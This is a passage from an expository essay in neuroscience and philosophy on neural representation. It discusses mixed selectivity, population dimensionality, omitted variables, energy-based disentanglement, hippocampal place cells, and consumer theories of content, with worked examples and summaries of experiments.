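A population code can also produce single cells with simple tuning. Suppose a third cell adds the activity of the first two. Its activity equals X, so it is pure even though both its inputs are mixed. Some philosophers think such downstream cells determine what the first two represent. The brain doesn't have to contain a cell like this, because the next stage could combine the inputs into another mixture. But where one exists, we can assign X to the pair at one stage and to a single cell at the next.

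Concept cells are the best candidates for single cells with contents of their own. Nearly all the cells in the story experiment kept the same preference in different stories. Strong selectivity was typical of the responsive units in the 2005 recordings, although Vaccari and colleagues regard a highly selective cell like the Aniston unit as a rare extreme in a continuous range of mixtures. If they are right, the cell's selectivity does not show that it has a special role. Many concept cells with much the same preference may still represent a person together. The population would then carry the content, but a researcher could learn most of it from one cell.

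Within one task, single cells can carry one variable while the population carries another. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the anterior intraparietal area of a tetraplegic patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder on either side of the body. Different groups of cells responded to the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, cells responded to random mixtures of the side of the body and whether the patient was imagining or attempting the movement. A researcher could therefore tell the body part from which cells were active, but would have to combine many cells to work out the side reliably.

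## How far do the findings depend on the variables the experimenter chose?

The tetraplegic patient's cells might have looked less mixed if the researchers had described the movements with different variables. A finding of mixed selectivity can also depend on what researchers leave out of the analysis, which task they use, and which combinations of the variables' values occur in it.

### One cell under several descriptions

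Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and a neuron fires at 5 + 10(X + Y) spikes per second. It has linear mixed selectivity for X and Y, but pure selectivity for their sum. In a more realistic example from Kaufman and colleagues, a neuron responds to both the size of a reward and its probability, but might have pure selectivity for the value of the action, which combines the two.

If value is reward size times probability, the cell mixes the two nonlinearly. For example, its firing rate might be 10 times the expected number of drops of juice. With rewards of 1 or 3 drops and probabilities of 0.2 or 0.8, raising the probability would increase the rate from 2 to 8 for the small reward and from 6 to 24 for the large one, so the effect of probability depends on size. But a researcher who analysed the logarithm of the firing rate would find no interaction, because the logarithm of a product is a sum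 of logarithms. Whether a cell counts as linear or nonlinear can therefore depend on the scale of measurement as well as on the variables.

Some properties of a population don't depend on which variables the experimenter uses to describe the conditions. Suppose three cells fire at 5 + 10X, 5 + 10Y and 5 + 10Z, where Z is the XOR of X and Y. Any two of these variables determine the third, so a researcher could describe the four conditions with any pair.

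| Variables used | Cell 1 (5 + 10X) | Cell 2 (5 + 10Y) | Cell 3 (5 + 10Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | pure | pure | nonlinear mixed |
| X and Z | pure | nonlinear mixed | pure |
| Y and Z | nonlinear mixed | pure | pure |

Each description leaves a different cell nonlinear. No pair of binary variables makes all three cells pure, because the four conditions form a tetrahedron, as in the picture task, rather than a flat shape. A linear readout can produce all 16 classifications of the conditions, whichever variables the researcher uses to describe them.

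Kaufman and colleagues point out that dimensionality is a property of a set of points, so researchers can measure it without knowing how the activity depends on the task's variables. The only choice that affects it is how they group trials into conditions. The high dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in prefrontal responses would therefore remain if the experimenter chose different variables, but the number of "pure" cells might change.

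### Variables left out of the analysis

Pohl and colleagues use their apple example to show how an omitted variable can mislead. A researcher looking for a response that represents ripeness uses a species whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green apples tend not to be. A response to colour will then seem to carry information about ripeness. Suppose both colours are equally common, 90% of red apples are ripe, 90% of green apples are unripe, and the response is a perfect guide to colour. Its sensitivity to ripeness is then 0.53, but this falls to 0 when colour is held fixed. The researcher can discover this only by including colour in the analysis, and only if some apples are red but unripe or green but ripe. Pohl and colleagues suggest using a species whose apples may be green even when ripe.

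An omitted variable can also make a pure cell look mixed. A neuron might fire at 20 spikes per second when a mouse moves its whiskers and stay silent otherwise. If the mouse moves them on 20% of trials when it neither goes left nor expects a large reward, on 50% when one of these is true, and on 80% when both are, the neuron's average rates are 4, 10, 10 and 16 spikes per second. A researcher who ignored the whiskers would report linear mixing of choice and reward. If the mouse instead moved its whiskers on 80% of trials when both were true and on 20% otherwise, the rates would be 4, 4, 4 and 16, and the mixing would look nonlinear. In that case the neuron would add a dimension to the population's average responses, but the dimension would come from the mouse's movements, not from a computation on choice and reward.

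Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, tracked mice with video and other sensors during a well-learned task while imaging their neural activity. Movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially those the task didn't require.

The same is true without a task. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (Stringer and Pachitariu, 2019) recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. It reduced a video of the mouse's face to a set of typical patterns and used these to predict a large fraction of the neural activity. Responses to visual stimuli added to this activity along separate directions in state space. A neuron in the visual cortex can therefore mix vision with movement while the population represents them separately.

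Unmeasured movement could explain some reported mixing, or movement could be one more variable that the cells mix. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* describes a test of this in a frontal area of the mouse brain. The researchers modelled each neuron's activity using the animal's choices, their outcomes, the history of earlier trials, the visual stimuli, and the animal's posture and movements. Posture and movement could not fully explain the signals about earlier trials. On average, the models predicted only 32.8% of the variation in activity on new trials. The rest may be noise or reflect unmeasured variables.

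### What one task can reveal

Dimensionality depends on the task, though not on how researchers describe it. Four conditions give four points in state space, which span at most three directions around their average, however many neurons the researchers record. Adding conditions raises this limit, but sometimes by less than their number suggests. Kaufman and colleagues point out that tuning curves are usually smooth, so dividing a continuous variable such as stimulus strength into more steps produces neighbouring conditions with similar responses.

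A brain area can also look simpler because the stimuli are simpler. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* reports that the variance of responses in mouse visual cortex followed a power law, in which the nth most important direction has a variance proportional to n^−α. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. If α is 2, it has a hundredth, so fewer directions account for most of the variance. α was larger when the images varied in fewer ways. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reports that noisy responses make this geometry hard to measure, particularly when there are more neurons than trials.

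A narrow task can hide mixing in single cells too. Kaufman and colleagues describe recordings from the piriform cortex, which processes smells, in animals that could encounter an odour at any arm of a four-arm maze. The activity of individual neurons varied with the animal's position as well as with the odour. Delivering every odour in one place would have hidden the effect of position.

In The Transmitter's *Dimensionality* (2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich warns that overemphasizing one interpretation of dimensionality may hinder progress in understanding the brain. The essay uses the example of an origami crane, which takes up three dimensions although the paper it is folded from is intrinsically two-dimensional. Neural activity can be similar. Suppose eight cells each respond to a different one of eight line orientations. Their responses span seven dimensions, although only orientation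 changes and no cell mixes variables. High dimensionality alone therefore does not show that a population represents many variables or that its cells mix them.

Dimensionality still limits what a linear readout can extract. A readout of the eight cells can pick out any of the 256 possible sets of orientations, while a readout of a single cell whose rate rose steadily with orientation could pick out only 16. This is a good reason to measure dimensionality, but it supports conclusions about readouts, and Perich's warning still applies to anyone who draws conclusions about content from dimensionality alone.

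### When do single-variable cells emerge?

So far, only the researcher's view of the cells' responses has changed, but the task can also change the responses themselves. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that firing rates can't be negative. If a cell fires below its baseline for some values of a variable, that baseline must be high enough to keep the rate from falling below zero, and a high baseline uses energy.

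Suppose two independent variables each range from −1 to 1, and a cell responds to 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. It needs a baseline of 1.4 to keep its firing rate from falling below zero. Two pure cells with the same weights need baselines of 0.8 and 0.6. If energy use is proportional to the square of the firing rate, the baseline uses 1.96 units of energy in the mixed cell, while the baselines in the two pure cells use 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The varying part of the responses uses the same energy either way, so the pure cells use less energy in total.

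Whittington and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every cell in the population that uses the least energy responds to at most one variable. The variables must be independent, the cells must respond to them linearly, and a linear readout of fixed total strength must reproduce the data exactly. The data must also combine the variables along perpendicular directions of equal length. The published theorem left the linearity of the cells implicit and required only a finite readout strength. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it, because the result fails without the stronger assumptions.

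Whittington and colleagues also trained artificial networks with several layers. When the data were nonlinear combinations of the variables, the early layers contained mixed cells and the later ones contained pure cells. They suggest that the theory could help explain concept cells, and why different neurons are active in different tasks when an animal has learned several.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that variables needn't be independent for separate cells to encode them. It matters more whether the variables can take their extreme values together. Consider a cell that adds two uncorrelated variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the cell needs a baseline of 2 to keep its activity from going negative. That baseline adds its square, 4, to the energy used, while two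 pure cells with baselines of 1 add only 2 in total. But if low values never occur together, and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed cell needs a baseline of only 1 and uses less energy than the two pure cells. The two arrangements use equal energy when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

The full condition depends on the extremes of the variables' joint range and on the correlations between pairs of variables. In one simulation, removing a single data point from a corner of the range changed the best solution from pure cells to mixed ones. In nonlinear networks, removing corners produced more mixing than an equally strong dependence between the variables that kept the corners. But the theory assumes that the network reproduces its variables perfectly, which makes a very rare combination as important as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored the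 rarest combinations.

Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why two experiments differed on whether grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at locations forming a hexagonal pattern, mix position with reward. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, and the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells mixed the two. Butler and colleagues alternated between randomly placed rewards and rewards at specific locations. The pattern rotated, but the cells still responded only to position. Position and reward weren't independent in either experiment, but only Butler and colleagues' design allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues also trained networks to report their position and their displacement from a reward. The networks kept separate cells for each as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and developed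 mixed cells when every room had fixed ones.

Cells in the brain may also mix variables because doing so saves energy when some combinations never occur, even if no downstream cell needs to compute anything like XOR. A laboratory task that leaves out some combinations could therefore encourage mixing that would be less common in a richer environment.

### Is mixing an artefact of human categories?

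A sceptic might go further and suggest that neurons are pure for the variables the brain uses, and look mixed only because researchers use different ones. Another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues shows how this could happen. A network had to track three objects as it moved through a series of rooms. The objects' positions were correlated, because in some rooms they lay close to a line, but every combination was possible. Each cell came to encode one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the third object's cells varied with the positions of both known objects, and would call those cells mixed.

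Dorrell and colleagues think this may often happen in exploratory studies of navigation, but not that it explains all mixing. They cite good evidence that some entorhinal cells respond to both position and velocity because they help update the animal's estimate of where it is. Their simulations with missing corners also count against the sceptic, because the networks developed cells that mixed variables even though the researchers had built the tasks from known ones.

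To support the sceptical view, researchers would need to find a natural set of variables under which most cells are pure. The set should have far fewer variables than there are cells, because otherwise each variable could simply restate one cell's responses. Most cells should also remain pure under the same variables when the animal learns a new task.

If the natural variables are weighted sums of the measured ones, researchers can look for signs of them without knowing what they are. Suppose we plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of its responses to X and Y. Neurons that respond only to X + Y would lie along one diagonal and those that respond only to X − Y along the other, so the points would cluster around these two lines even though the researcher had chosen the wrong axes. Several of the tests that Kaufman and colleagues review look for this clustering by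 comparing the neurons' directions from the origin with what random mixing would produce.

The results vary between brain areas. In the inferior temporal cortex, which helps animals recognise objects, Whittington and colleagues cite three studies in which neurons aligned with the factors that generate the images. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of the orbitofrontal cortex in which rats used clicks and flashes to judge the probability and volume of a reward. The neurons formed clear clusters, but the researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster. In the mouse cortex, Posani and colleagues found significant clusters in only a few regions, though Technology Networks' *The Majority of Neurons May Not Have One Job* reports that the researchers could predict a neuron's region from its responses with surprising accuracy.

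These searches could miss a natural set of variables. The tests become less powerful as the number of variables grows, and they can't detect a variable left out of the analysis, such as the third object. So for any particular cell, the sceptic may be right that a better description would make it pure.

Mixing is much harder to explain away by choosing different variables in a whole population than in a single cell. Five binary variables are enough to distinguish the 24 conditions of the monkeys' memory task. But the responses spanned nearly every available dimension. If they spanned all of them, making every cell depend on only one variable would take at least 23 binary variables, or variables with so many values that they would do little more than list the conditions.

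## Do hippocampal place cells represent place?

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when an animal is in a particular part of its environment, called the cell's place field. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, notes that the literature closely associates these cells with "the representation of space". But their firing can also change with the colour of a box, the route an animal is about to take or the pitch of a tone, so location may be only one of several variables that describe their firing.

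### The discovery and the map hypothesis

*Investigating neural representations* (Bechtel, 2014) traces the early research. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from 76 hippocampal neurons in rats on a testing platform. Eight fired only or mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a certain way, and only while an experimenter lightly held the rat. Another 14 seemed to respond to arousal or attention, and 21 to movement. From this rather thin evidence, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed that the hippocampus provides the rest of the brain with a map of space.

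Soon afterwards, James Ranck recorded cells that he concluded were the same type, but he was looking for links to behaviour. He described some of them as firing when a rat approached water, drank it, or found none where there was usually some. He acknowledged that location might explain all of their firing.

O'Keefe's next study, in 1976, suggested that location was the better description. The rats now ran freely on a maze with three arms, and 26 of 50 cells responded mainly to location. Twenty of these fired whenever the rat was in the cell's preferred place. The other six fired most when the rat failed to find the expected food or water there and began to sniff around. The cells kept responding in the dark and after O'Keefe replaced an arm with another of the same size, so they didn't depend on what the rat could currently see or on the smell and feel of a particular arm.

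O'Keefe and Conway then tested whether the cells signalled a stimulus or the place itself. They put four cues on the walls of an enclosure. No single cue seemed to control the cells, and any of several pairs could be enough for normal firing. Without any of the four cues, the cells fired everywhere, and faster than before. This suggests that the rats used the cues to work out where they were, and that the cells' firing depended on this estimate of location.

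O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the map hypothesis in a 1978 book. They drew on the psychologist Edward Tolman, who had inferred that rats have a "cognitive map" because they could take more direct routes to a goal than the ones they had learned. Neighbouring place cells don't stand for neighbouring places, so if the cells form a map, the relations between places must correspond to functional relations between cells rather than to their physical arrangement. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has observed a structure of this kind in neuronal activity at any scale. Even if that is right, place cells could still represent places, because each could indicate a location without the relations between cells mirroring those between locations.

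### Same place, different firing

In 2005, Leutgeb and colleagues recorded from rats in boxes of different shapes or colours in one room, and in identical boxes in different rooms. When only the box changed, the cells kept their place fields, but their firing rates often changed by a factor of about ten (rate remapping). When the room changed, both the fields and the rates changed (global remapping). Leutgeb and colleagues proposed that which cells are active carries information about location, while their firing rates carry information about other features of the situation.

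An invented cell shows why this proposal is attractive. Suppose a rat spends equal time in each of four places in a box, which is equally often black or white. In the first place, the cell fires at 20 spikes per second if the box is white and at 2 if it is black. It never fires in the other three places. Without noise, it carries 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the place and 0.25 of the 1 bit needed to identify the colour. Its specificity to place is 0.76, and its invariance to colour is 0. But a readout that registers only whether the cell fires would depend on place alone. The cell's response therefore has two aspects, whether it fires and how fast, which could represent two features, unlike the responses of the AND and XOR cells discussed earlier.

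Global remapping is harder to reconcile with the idea that each cell represents a place. O'Keefe and Conway found that 15 of 34 cells had fields on both a platform and a T-shaped maze, with no obvious relation between the two fields. Suppose a cell fires in the first of four positions in one room and the third of four in another. The cell provides 0.31 bits about which of the four positions the rat occupies if the observer doesn't know the room, and 0.81 bits if the observer does. The cell alone provides no information about the room, but the other active cells may.

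A place cell's firing can also vary when the animal is in the same place in the same maze. Wood and colleagues (2000) recorded from rats that alternated between left and right turns at the end of a central stem. About two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem before left turns than before right turns, even after the researchers allowed for differences in running speed, heading and position. A left turn normally followed a right turn, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the cells' firing depended on where the rat was going or where it had been.

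In 2017, Aronov, Nevers and Tank tested whether hippocampal cells can fire selectively for something other than location. Their rats used a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone and released it in a target range to earn a reward. The pitch rose at different speeds across trials, so the researchers could distinguish the effect of pitch from that of elapsed time. Many hippocampal cells fired around a particular pitch, and some of these also had place fields when the rats explored an enclosure. The cells responded much less when the rats heard the sounds without performing the task, so they weren't simply responding to sound.

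### Five accounts of one cell

Suppose a cell fires on the stem of the maze only before left turns. Someone who thinks it represents place could say that it represents a stretch of the stem, and that the coming turn only affects whether this cell or another one represents that stretch. On this view, location should limit where a cell can fire, while context changes how much it fires there. The left-turn cell should therefore be silent elsewhere in the maze, and other cells should represent the same stretch before right turns. Rate remapping fits this view well. The tone experiment fits only if a pitch counts as a place on an abstract scale, but then "place" no longer means a location in the environment.

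Eichenbaum thought that the hippocampus relates events to the contexts in which they occur. On this account, the cell represents something like passing this part of the stem on a left-turn trial. Hippocampal cells look spatial in many experiments because the rats mostly just move around. The account predicts that some cells will distinguish episodes that the animal needs to keep apart, even when its location and movements are the same, while others will respond to what the episodes share. Wood and colleagues found both kinds. The results with tones are also unsurprising on this account. But almost any pattern of firing could correspond to some event, so the account is hard to test unless researchers specify the relevant events in advance.

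Recordings from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, lend this account some support. Fyhn and colleagues found in 2004 that neurons there, later identified as grid cells, already carry accurate information about location. The fields of two grid cells keep the same spatial relation to each other across environments, and researchers have not found grid cells to change when changes to a box cause only rate remapping in place cells. Bechtel describes the resulting view, in which the hippocampus may contribute mainly by linking other information to a map it receives from elsewhere.

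Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that place cells represent predictions. They divide a task into states, such as locations, and suppose that each cell has a preferred state. The cell's firing in the current state s is proportional to how soon and how often the animal is likely to visit the preferred state s′:

M(s, s′) = E[n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + …]

Here nₜ is 1 if the animal is in s′ after t steps and 0 if it isn't, E is the average over the routes the animal might take, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later visits less weight. On a one-way track with γ = 0.5, a cell that prefers the fourth location has values of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at the first four locations and 0 after that. Its field therefore extends backwards. Researchers had already observed fields shifting backwards as rats repeatedly ran along a track.

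If the left-turn cell works like this, it may signal that the rat will soon reach the left arm. Its firing on the stem should fade if the rat stops taking that route, even though the maze is unchanged. But if the states are only locations, the formula gives the same value on the stem whether the rat is about to turn left or right. The theory can explain the left-turn cell only if "on the stem before a left turn" and "on the stem before a right turn" are different states, so it needs an account of how the brain divides a task into states.

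Two other theories address this by proposing that the hippocampus infers hidden states, which are conditions the animal can't observe directly. Sanders and colleagues argued in 2020 that remapping reflects the animal's beliefs about which context it is in. Raju and colleagues' 2024 model learns only from sequences of sensations, without coordinates. If the same sensation occurs in different sequences, the model can assign it to different hidden states. Many of these states look like place fields when researchers plot them on a map of the room.

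On either theory, the left-turn cell represents a state such as "on the stem with a left turn due". It should fire when the rat believes a left turn is due, even if the rat is wrong. Hidden states could also explain why remapping can be slow. When Lever and colleagues moved rats between a circular and a square box, the cells at first had matching fields in both. The fields then diverged, which took five days in one rat and longer in others. To use invented numbers, if a rat starts with odds of nine to one that the two boxes are the same context, and each day's experience is twice as likely if there are two contexts, the odds will favour two contexts from the fourth day, when they reach 16 to 9.

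The fifth possibility is that only the population represents anything. Pohl and colleagues report that researchers can infer the animal's position from the hippocampal population at every location they have investigated. The left-turn cell would then be one contributor among many, and a suitable readout should recover the rat's position before either turn. This view leaves open what the population represents, which could be an event or a hidden state as easily as a place.

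| What the left-turn cell represents | It misfires if it fires when |
|---|---|
| A place | the rat is not on that stretch of the stem |
| An event in context | the rat is not passing that stretch on the way to a left turn |
| A predicted state | the rat is not about to reach the left arm |
| An inferred hidden state | the rat is elsewhere, or a right turn is due |
| Nothing by itself | never, because only the population's activity can be mistaken |

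### Evidence from mistakes

The table gives a reason to look at trials on which the rat turns the wrong way. If the left-turn cell fires and the rat turns left when it should have turned right, the cell's firing misrepresents the hidden state but correctly represents the place, the event and the arm the rat is about to reach.

Pastalkova and colleagues (2008) recorded from rats that ran in a wheel before choosing one of two arms of a figure-eight maze. The pattern of activity during the run predicted which arm the rat would choose, even when it chose the wrong one. The rats ran in the same wheel before both choices, so their location can't explain the difference in activity. But the result fits the other accounts. When a rat chose wrongly, the activity may have correctly predicted what it was about to do, or it may have misrepresented which arm it should choose next and so led it to the wrong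 one.

O'Keefe and Speakman had found something similar for location in 1987. Their rats had to find a goal on a plus-shaped maze. The goal's position was fixed relative to a set of cues, which the experimenters rotated between trials. The cells kept their fields after the experimenters removed the cues and made the rats wait, and even after a forced detour. When rats chose the wrong arm, the fields tended to be where they would have been if that arm had been the goal. This looks like misrepresentation of place, because the cells fired as though the rat were somewhere else relative to the cues, and the rat behaved accordingly.

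A displaced place field is not always an error. Muller and Kubie put rats in a cylinder with a white card on the wall, then rotated the card by 90 degrees. In all but one case, the place fields rotated with it, so the cells fired in the wrong places relative to the room but the right places relative to the card. We can't call this a mistake without knowing which frame of reference the cell uses. Pohl and colleagues note that some place cells keep their fields at a fixed position relative to a reward or landmark, while others follow absolute position.

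Experiments in which the animal's history matters also support the accounts based on inference. Quirk and colleagues found in 1990 that turning off the lights while a rat was in a familiar enclosure had little effect on its place cells. But when they put the rat into the same enclosure in the dark, about half the cells stopped responding or had very different fields. The enclosure and the darkness were the same in both cases, so a cell that simply represented a place in that enclosure should have behaved the same way. A rat that had been there with the lights on had better evidence about where it was.

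Experience may also explain why two experiments on the shape of the box gave different results. Muller and Kubie found that replacing a cylinder with a rectangular box caused global remapping, whereas Leutgeb and colleagues saw mainly changes in firing rate. Bechtel mentions that Muller and Kubie's rats may already have learned to treat the two boxes as separate places, because they had first trained in both while the boxes stood side by side.

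### What happens if researchers activate the cells?

A correlation with errors doesn't prove that place cells cause them. Robinson and colleagues tested causation more directly in 2020 by using light to activate chosen cells in mice running through a virtual environment. According to Pohl and colleagues, activating cells with fields at a rewarded or starting location led the mice to behave as if they were there. Pohl and colleagues also describe an experiment that paired a place cell's spontaneous firing during sleep with rewarding brain stimulation. After waking, the animal headed for the cell's place field.

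These experiments are good evidence that later processes use the information place cells carry, and Pohl and colleagues conclude that the cells function as representations of spatial location. But contents other than location could also explain the behaviour. A mouse might lick for a reward because activity in its hippocampus represents the rewarded place, the event of arriving there, or the state in which licking produces a reward. In the sleep experiment, the animal went to a particular place, which makes location a more natural interpretation, though representing a hidden state tied to that place would have the same effect.

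### Does it matter that researchers treat them as representations?

Philosophers such as Ramsey and Frances Egan doubt that scientists need to attribute content to cells like these to explain what the cells do. In Egan's view, a theory of cognition describes a mathematical computation, and attributing content to it is an informal gloss that relates the computation to the abilities we want to explain. Ramsey holds that a neuron that responds to something may be only a switch in a causal chain, whatever researchers call it.

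Bechtel replies that the research on place cells makes little sense if its claims about representation are only a gloss. Early on, O'Keefe proposed what the cells represent, and this led researchers to ask how the cells identify a place, where the information comes from, and what later processes do with it. To answer these questions, they removed cues, rotated cards, moved rats between rooms and recorded from the entorhinal cortex. They revised the proposal as they learned more. Bechtel links this to a view of the brain as a control system, which needs internal states that carry information about things it isn't in contact with so that it can direct an animal's behaviour towards a distant goal.

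This is a strong reply to the claim that scientists add content only once the explanation is complete. It is weaker as evidence that the cells represent place, because a productive research programme can start from a mistaken hypothesis. Ranck began with behaviour instead of location, and his work also led to further questions about the same cells. Bechtel recognises that the research could eventually stall and give way to an approach without representations. The case against Ramsey therefore depends more on the experimental findings, particularly those involving mistakes and interventions, than on the researchers' aims.

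### Place-like units in networks that never learned about space

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, an eLife preprint by Luo and colleagues, challenges the practice of inferring a cell's function from its tuning. The researchers simulated an agent in a virtual laboratory and collected 24 views from each of 289 locations. They fed the views into artificial networks designed to recognise objects, including untrained ones with random connections. Many units met common criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a certain way) or border cells (which fire near walls), and many qualified as more than one type. A linear decoder could estimate the agent's position from the units' activity, even in the untrained networks.

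Views from neighbouring locations tend to be similar, so a unit that responds to some visual pattern will often respond throughout a region of the room. This can happen even if no part of the network uses the response for navigation.

The researchers then removed the units with the strongest place fields and trained a new decoder on the rest. Its accuracy barely fell, about as much as when they removed the same number of units at random. Accuracy fell further when they removed the units that the original decoder relied on most, but the remaining units still carried information about position. Luo and colleagues conclude that the familiar cell types may be unavoidable by-products of complex networks, with no special role in spatial cognition.

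The published reviews list several differences between these units and place cells in animals. Place cells can keep their fields in darkness, where a network that works only from images would have no information to use. Most of the spatially tuned units also depended on the direction of view, and only a small minority responded to place regardless of direction, unlike in the hippocampus. One reviewer also objects that decoding a position is not the same as navigating, and that the preprint leaves out experiments that manipulated place cells, including the one by Robinson and colleagues.

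The removal test is also limited because it involves training a new decoder. This shows that the remaining units carry enough information, but a downstream neuron in the brain has connections suited to the cells it already receives input from, so it might depend on place cells even if it could work without them given different connections. To show that the place-like units were unnecessary in a working system, the researchers would need to remove them without retraining the readout and test whether the system could still navigate.

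In their response, the researchers say that the networks are a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that anyone who claims a special role for a cell type should rule that hypothesis out. This seems reasonable, and it is a strong reason not to infer what a cell represents from its place field alone. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* applies a related idea to the hippocampus itself, and argues that dedicated connections that learn about place cannot easily explain many of the cells' properties. But the brain could come to use tuning that random connections produced, so explaining where a cell's tuning came from doesn't settle whether the cell represents anything.

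### Which account does the evidence favour?

Pohl and colleagues treat spatial location as one of their main examples of a mature line of research, with evidence on all four of their measures. The hippocampal population is sensitive to location throughout an environment. Place cells need some cues, but their responses are invariant to any particular cue. Pohl and colleagues consider the cells specific to location because changing such cues doesn't make them fire. They also take the stimulation experiments to show functionality.

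The claim about specificity is the weakest part of this case. Changing the colour of a box may not make a cell fire outside its field, but it can change the firing rate inside the field by a factor of ten. By Pohl and colleagues' own formula, a cell like that is not fully specific to location. The evidence about invariance is also mixed, since cells may tolerate the loss of one cue but remap when the room or the animal's experience changes. These results count against the claim that each place cell represents only a place, but they are compatible with a population that represents location, as long as a readout can separate location from everything else that affects the cells.

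The best supported of the five accounts seems to be that the hippocampal population represents the animal's inferred state, which in most experiments includes its location. This explains why fields can follow an animal's mistakes, why the same dark enclosure can produce different firing, and why cells can respond to pitch when the task depends on it. The older view is still partly right, because an animal that needs to find its way around must infer where it is. The account of events in context explains many of the same results, and this evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. A state could also include predictions about where the animal will go next, so Stachenfeld and colleagues' theory may describe how the population represents states rather than compete with the inferred-state account.

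"Hidden state" could become another name for whatever makes a cell fire. To avoid this, researchers would need to work out, before looking at the recordings, which states an animal could have inferred from its experience. They could also activate left-turn cells on the stem when a right turn is due. If the cells represent only the rat's location, it should still turn right. If they represent a state in which a left turn is due, the rat should be more likely to turn left, though it might also do so if they represent a prediction or a planned route. Activating the same cells elsewhere in the maze would show whether their effect on the rat's choice depends on where the rat is.

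## Do the downstream readers of a neuron fix what it represents?

If activating left-turn cells made a rat turn left, this would show that their firing causes left turns as well as correlating with them. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that such effects determine what neurons represent. They would find out what a mixed-selective cell represents by looking at the cells and brain areas that receive its spikes, often called its readers.

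### Consumers and readers

The philosophical version belongs to the family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In these theories, what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book and a 1989 paper, emphasises the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. In her theory, a state represents the condition that must hold for its consumer to do its job in the way that selection favoured.

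One of her examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Other beavers dive when they hear the slap. Diving helped earlier beavers only when danger was near, so the slap represents danger. It would still represent danger even if most slaps were false alarms, provided the true alarms saved enough beavers.

Millikan's theory therefore explains how a state can be mistaken. Suppose the prefrontal cell that responds to red, a rule and a reward sends its spikes to a neuron that makes a monkey press a lever, and pressing helps the monkey only when a reward is due. On this theory, the cell would represent that a reward is due, and firing at a red stimulus when no reward was due would be an error. The cell would represent this even if colour explained most of the variation in its firing, so naming a cell after its best predictor can misstate what the theory says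 it represents.

Neuroscientists have proposed similar ideas. Christopher deCharms and Anthony Zador argued in 2000 that a neural representation has both a content and a function, where the function is the signal's effect on later processing and behaviour. György Buzsáki argued in 2010 that even the grouping of neurons into assemblies depends on a reader. A cortical neuron combines inputs that arrive within a few tens of milliseconds of each other. On his view, cells belong to the same assembly if their spikes reach a reader within that time and together change its firing.

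### How a reader extracts a variable

In the earlier two-cell example, the cells' activities add up to X and differ by Y. A reader with weights (1, 1) therefore extracts X, and a reader with weights (1, −1) extracts Y, although both receive the same spikes. (Most cortical neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, so a negative weight usually requires an inhibitory cell in between.) The table shows how each reader's input changes with the two cells' activity.

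| Change in the two cells | Reader with weights (1, 1) | Reader with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | +2 |
| +1, 0 | +1 | +1 |

A change has no effect on a reader if the reader's weights cancel it. For N cells with weights w₁ to w_N, this happens whenever the changes d₁ to d_N satisfy

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N = 0

The activity of 100 cells can vary in 100 independent directions, but a reader that sums its inputs responds to only one. Ten readers with independent weights still leave 90 directions that affect none of them.

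Suppose that X is the distance to a piece of fruit, Y is its brightness, and the reader with weights (1, 1) controls how far a monkey reaches. The monkey gets the fruit only if the cells' total activity matches the distance. If noise raises both cells' activity by the same amount, the pair is wrong about X but not Y, and the monkey reaches too far. The reach depends only on the total, so this reader's role gives no reason to say that either cell represents distance by itself.

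### Can a neuron be a consumer?

The immediate reader of a neuron's spikes is usually another neuron. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao questioned whether a neuron is the right kind of consumer to fix what those spikes represent. She argued that a receiver must be able to use signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. A single neuron meets neither condition well, because its immediate environment consists mostly of other cells and it can do little except fire more or less.

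*Evolving Enactivism* quotes Cao's view that neurons, and even whole neural populations, could receive only "vanishingly little" content. She allows that a neuron may count as a receiver because of the behavior of its postsynaptic density, a structure on the receiving side of a synapse. But she thinks the best example of a system that uses meaningful information is a whole organism, which has the flexibility and the competence to act.

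Her argument creates a dilemma for the view that a cell's readers determine its content. If the consumer is the next neuron, it is hard to see why the content would concern something as remote as a piece of fruit. If the consumer is the whole monkey, the content can concern fruit, but the monkey consumes every neuron's signals, so this doesn't tell us which neurons represent the distance. A reasonable solution is to trace how a cell's spikes contribute, through successive readers, to what the monkey does. The connections would identify the cell's contribution, and the monkey's success or failure would link it to the fruit.

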